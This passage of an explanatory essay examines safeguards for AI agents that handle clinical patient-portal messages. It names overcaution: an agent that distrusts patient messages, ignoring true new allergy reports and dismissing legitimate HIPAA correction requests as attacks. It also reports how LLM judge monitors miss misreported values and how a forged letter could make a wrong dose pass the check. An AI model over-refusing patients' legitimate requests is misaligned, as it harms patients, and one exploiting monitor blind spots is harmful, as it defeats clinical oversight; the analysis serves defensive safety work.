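*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they sent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which drafts often missed clinical context. The frequent editing is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that clinicians read the drafts,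 but a doctor can shorten a reply and warm up its tone while leaving a wrong dose in place.

Approval might work better if doctors had a narrower question to answer. For the warfarin refill, the screen could show the two doses, who supplied each one, and that nobody has phoned the cardiologist yet. This would at least direct the doctor to the dose in doubt, but whether it would improve approval is a guess, because the simulation didn't test such a design.

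### Can another model check the order?

A hospital could also have a second model, called a judge, check the agent's work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six open models as judges of agents working in a simulated record system. The experiment started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one error inserted. Every judge assessed the correct and faulty versions separately, and its score was

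Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | correct run)

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about 0, the same as a judge that flags everything or nothing, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Their score rose to 0.75 when they also saw the agent's steps, its reasoning and the data the record system had returned.

The table compares a majority vote of the judges, given all that information, with a conventional program that checked each run against fixed rules.

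| Inserted error | Cases | Caught by the judges | Caught by the rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 35% | 70% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 90% | 100% |
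| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 416 | 87% | 71% |

Together, the judges and the checker caught 97% of the errors, because each caught errors the other missed. But the checker's rules were written for the benchmark's ten kinds of task, and a clinic would have to write and maintain rules for every kind of order its agent prepares.

The judges had the most trouble detecting misreported values. These errors are also the closest to the warfarin problem, because a summary that gives 7.5 mg as the clinic's own dose misreports a value in the record. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had declared a faulty run safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged the contradiction with the record in its explanation. The judges caught more misreported values when they weren't shown the agent's reasoning, so a hospital may do better to give the judge the source data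 without that reasoning.

Medical training didn't help MedGemma 27B, which missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for detectors of planted text. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right.

The six judges are small models by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones would probably catch more. But the experiment assumes the record is true. If a forged letter put 7.5 mg in the chart, an order for 7.5 mg matches the source, and the judge is unlikely to flag it unless its input also shows who wrote the letter.

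### The cost of too much suspicion

An agent that ignores everything a patient says unless the record confirms it will ignore false reports of allergies, but it will also ignore true reports of new ones, because a newly discovered allergy isn't in the record yet. This risk is realistic, since GPT-5.4 already gave patients' statements very little weight in Linzmayer and Elhadad's study.

Checking everything isn't a practical alternative. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* estimates that a primary care physician spends an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. If one message in ten contained a claim that needed a five-minute phone call, the calls would take

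15 × 5 = 75 minutes

and nearly double the time the inbox takes. Some requests can't wait for that. Antiviral drugs for Covid-19, for instance, have to start within five days of the first symptoms.

The delays caused by an agent that distrusts messages would also do the most harm to poorer patients. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* notes that message backlogs are concentrated in clinics that serve these patients, who also wait longer for appointments. For many of them, a written message is the quickest way to reach a doctor. A patient who has to prove what the cardiologist said may also be slower to report the next change.

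The privacy rule of HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, also gives patients the right to ask a clinic to correct their record. The clinic has 60 days to act, with one possible extension of 30 days. It can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it and is still available to deal with the request. A clinic that refuses must explain why in writing and let the patient add a statement of disagreement.

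This right is consistent with the table because it lets the patient request a change but not make it. But "please remove the penicillin allergy from my chart" looks much like an attempt to tamper with the record. If an agent dismisses the message as an attack, the request could go unanswered past the 60-day deadline. The agent should pass the message to the staff who handle corrections and leave the allergy warning in place until they decide.
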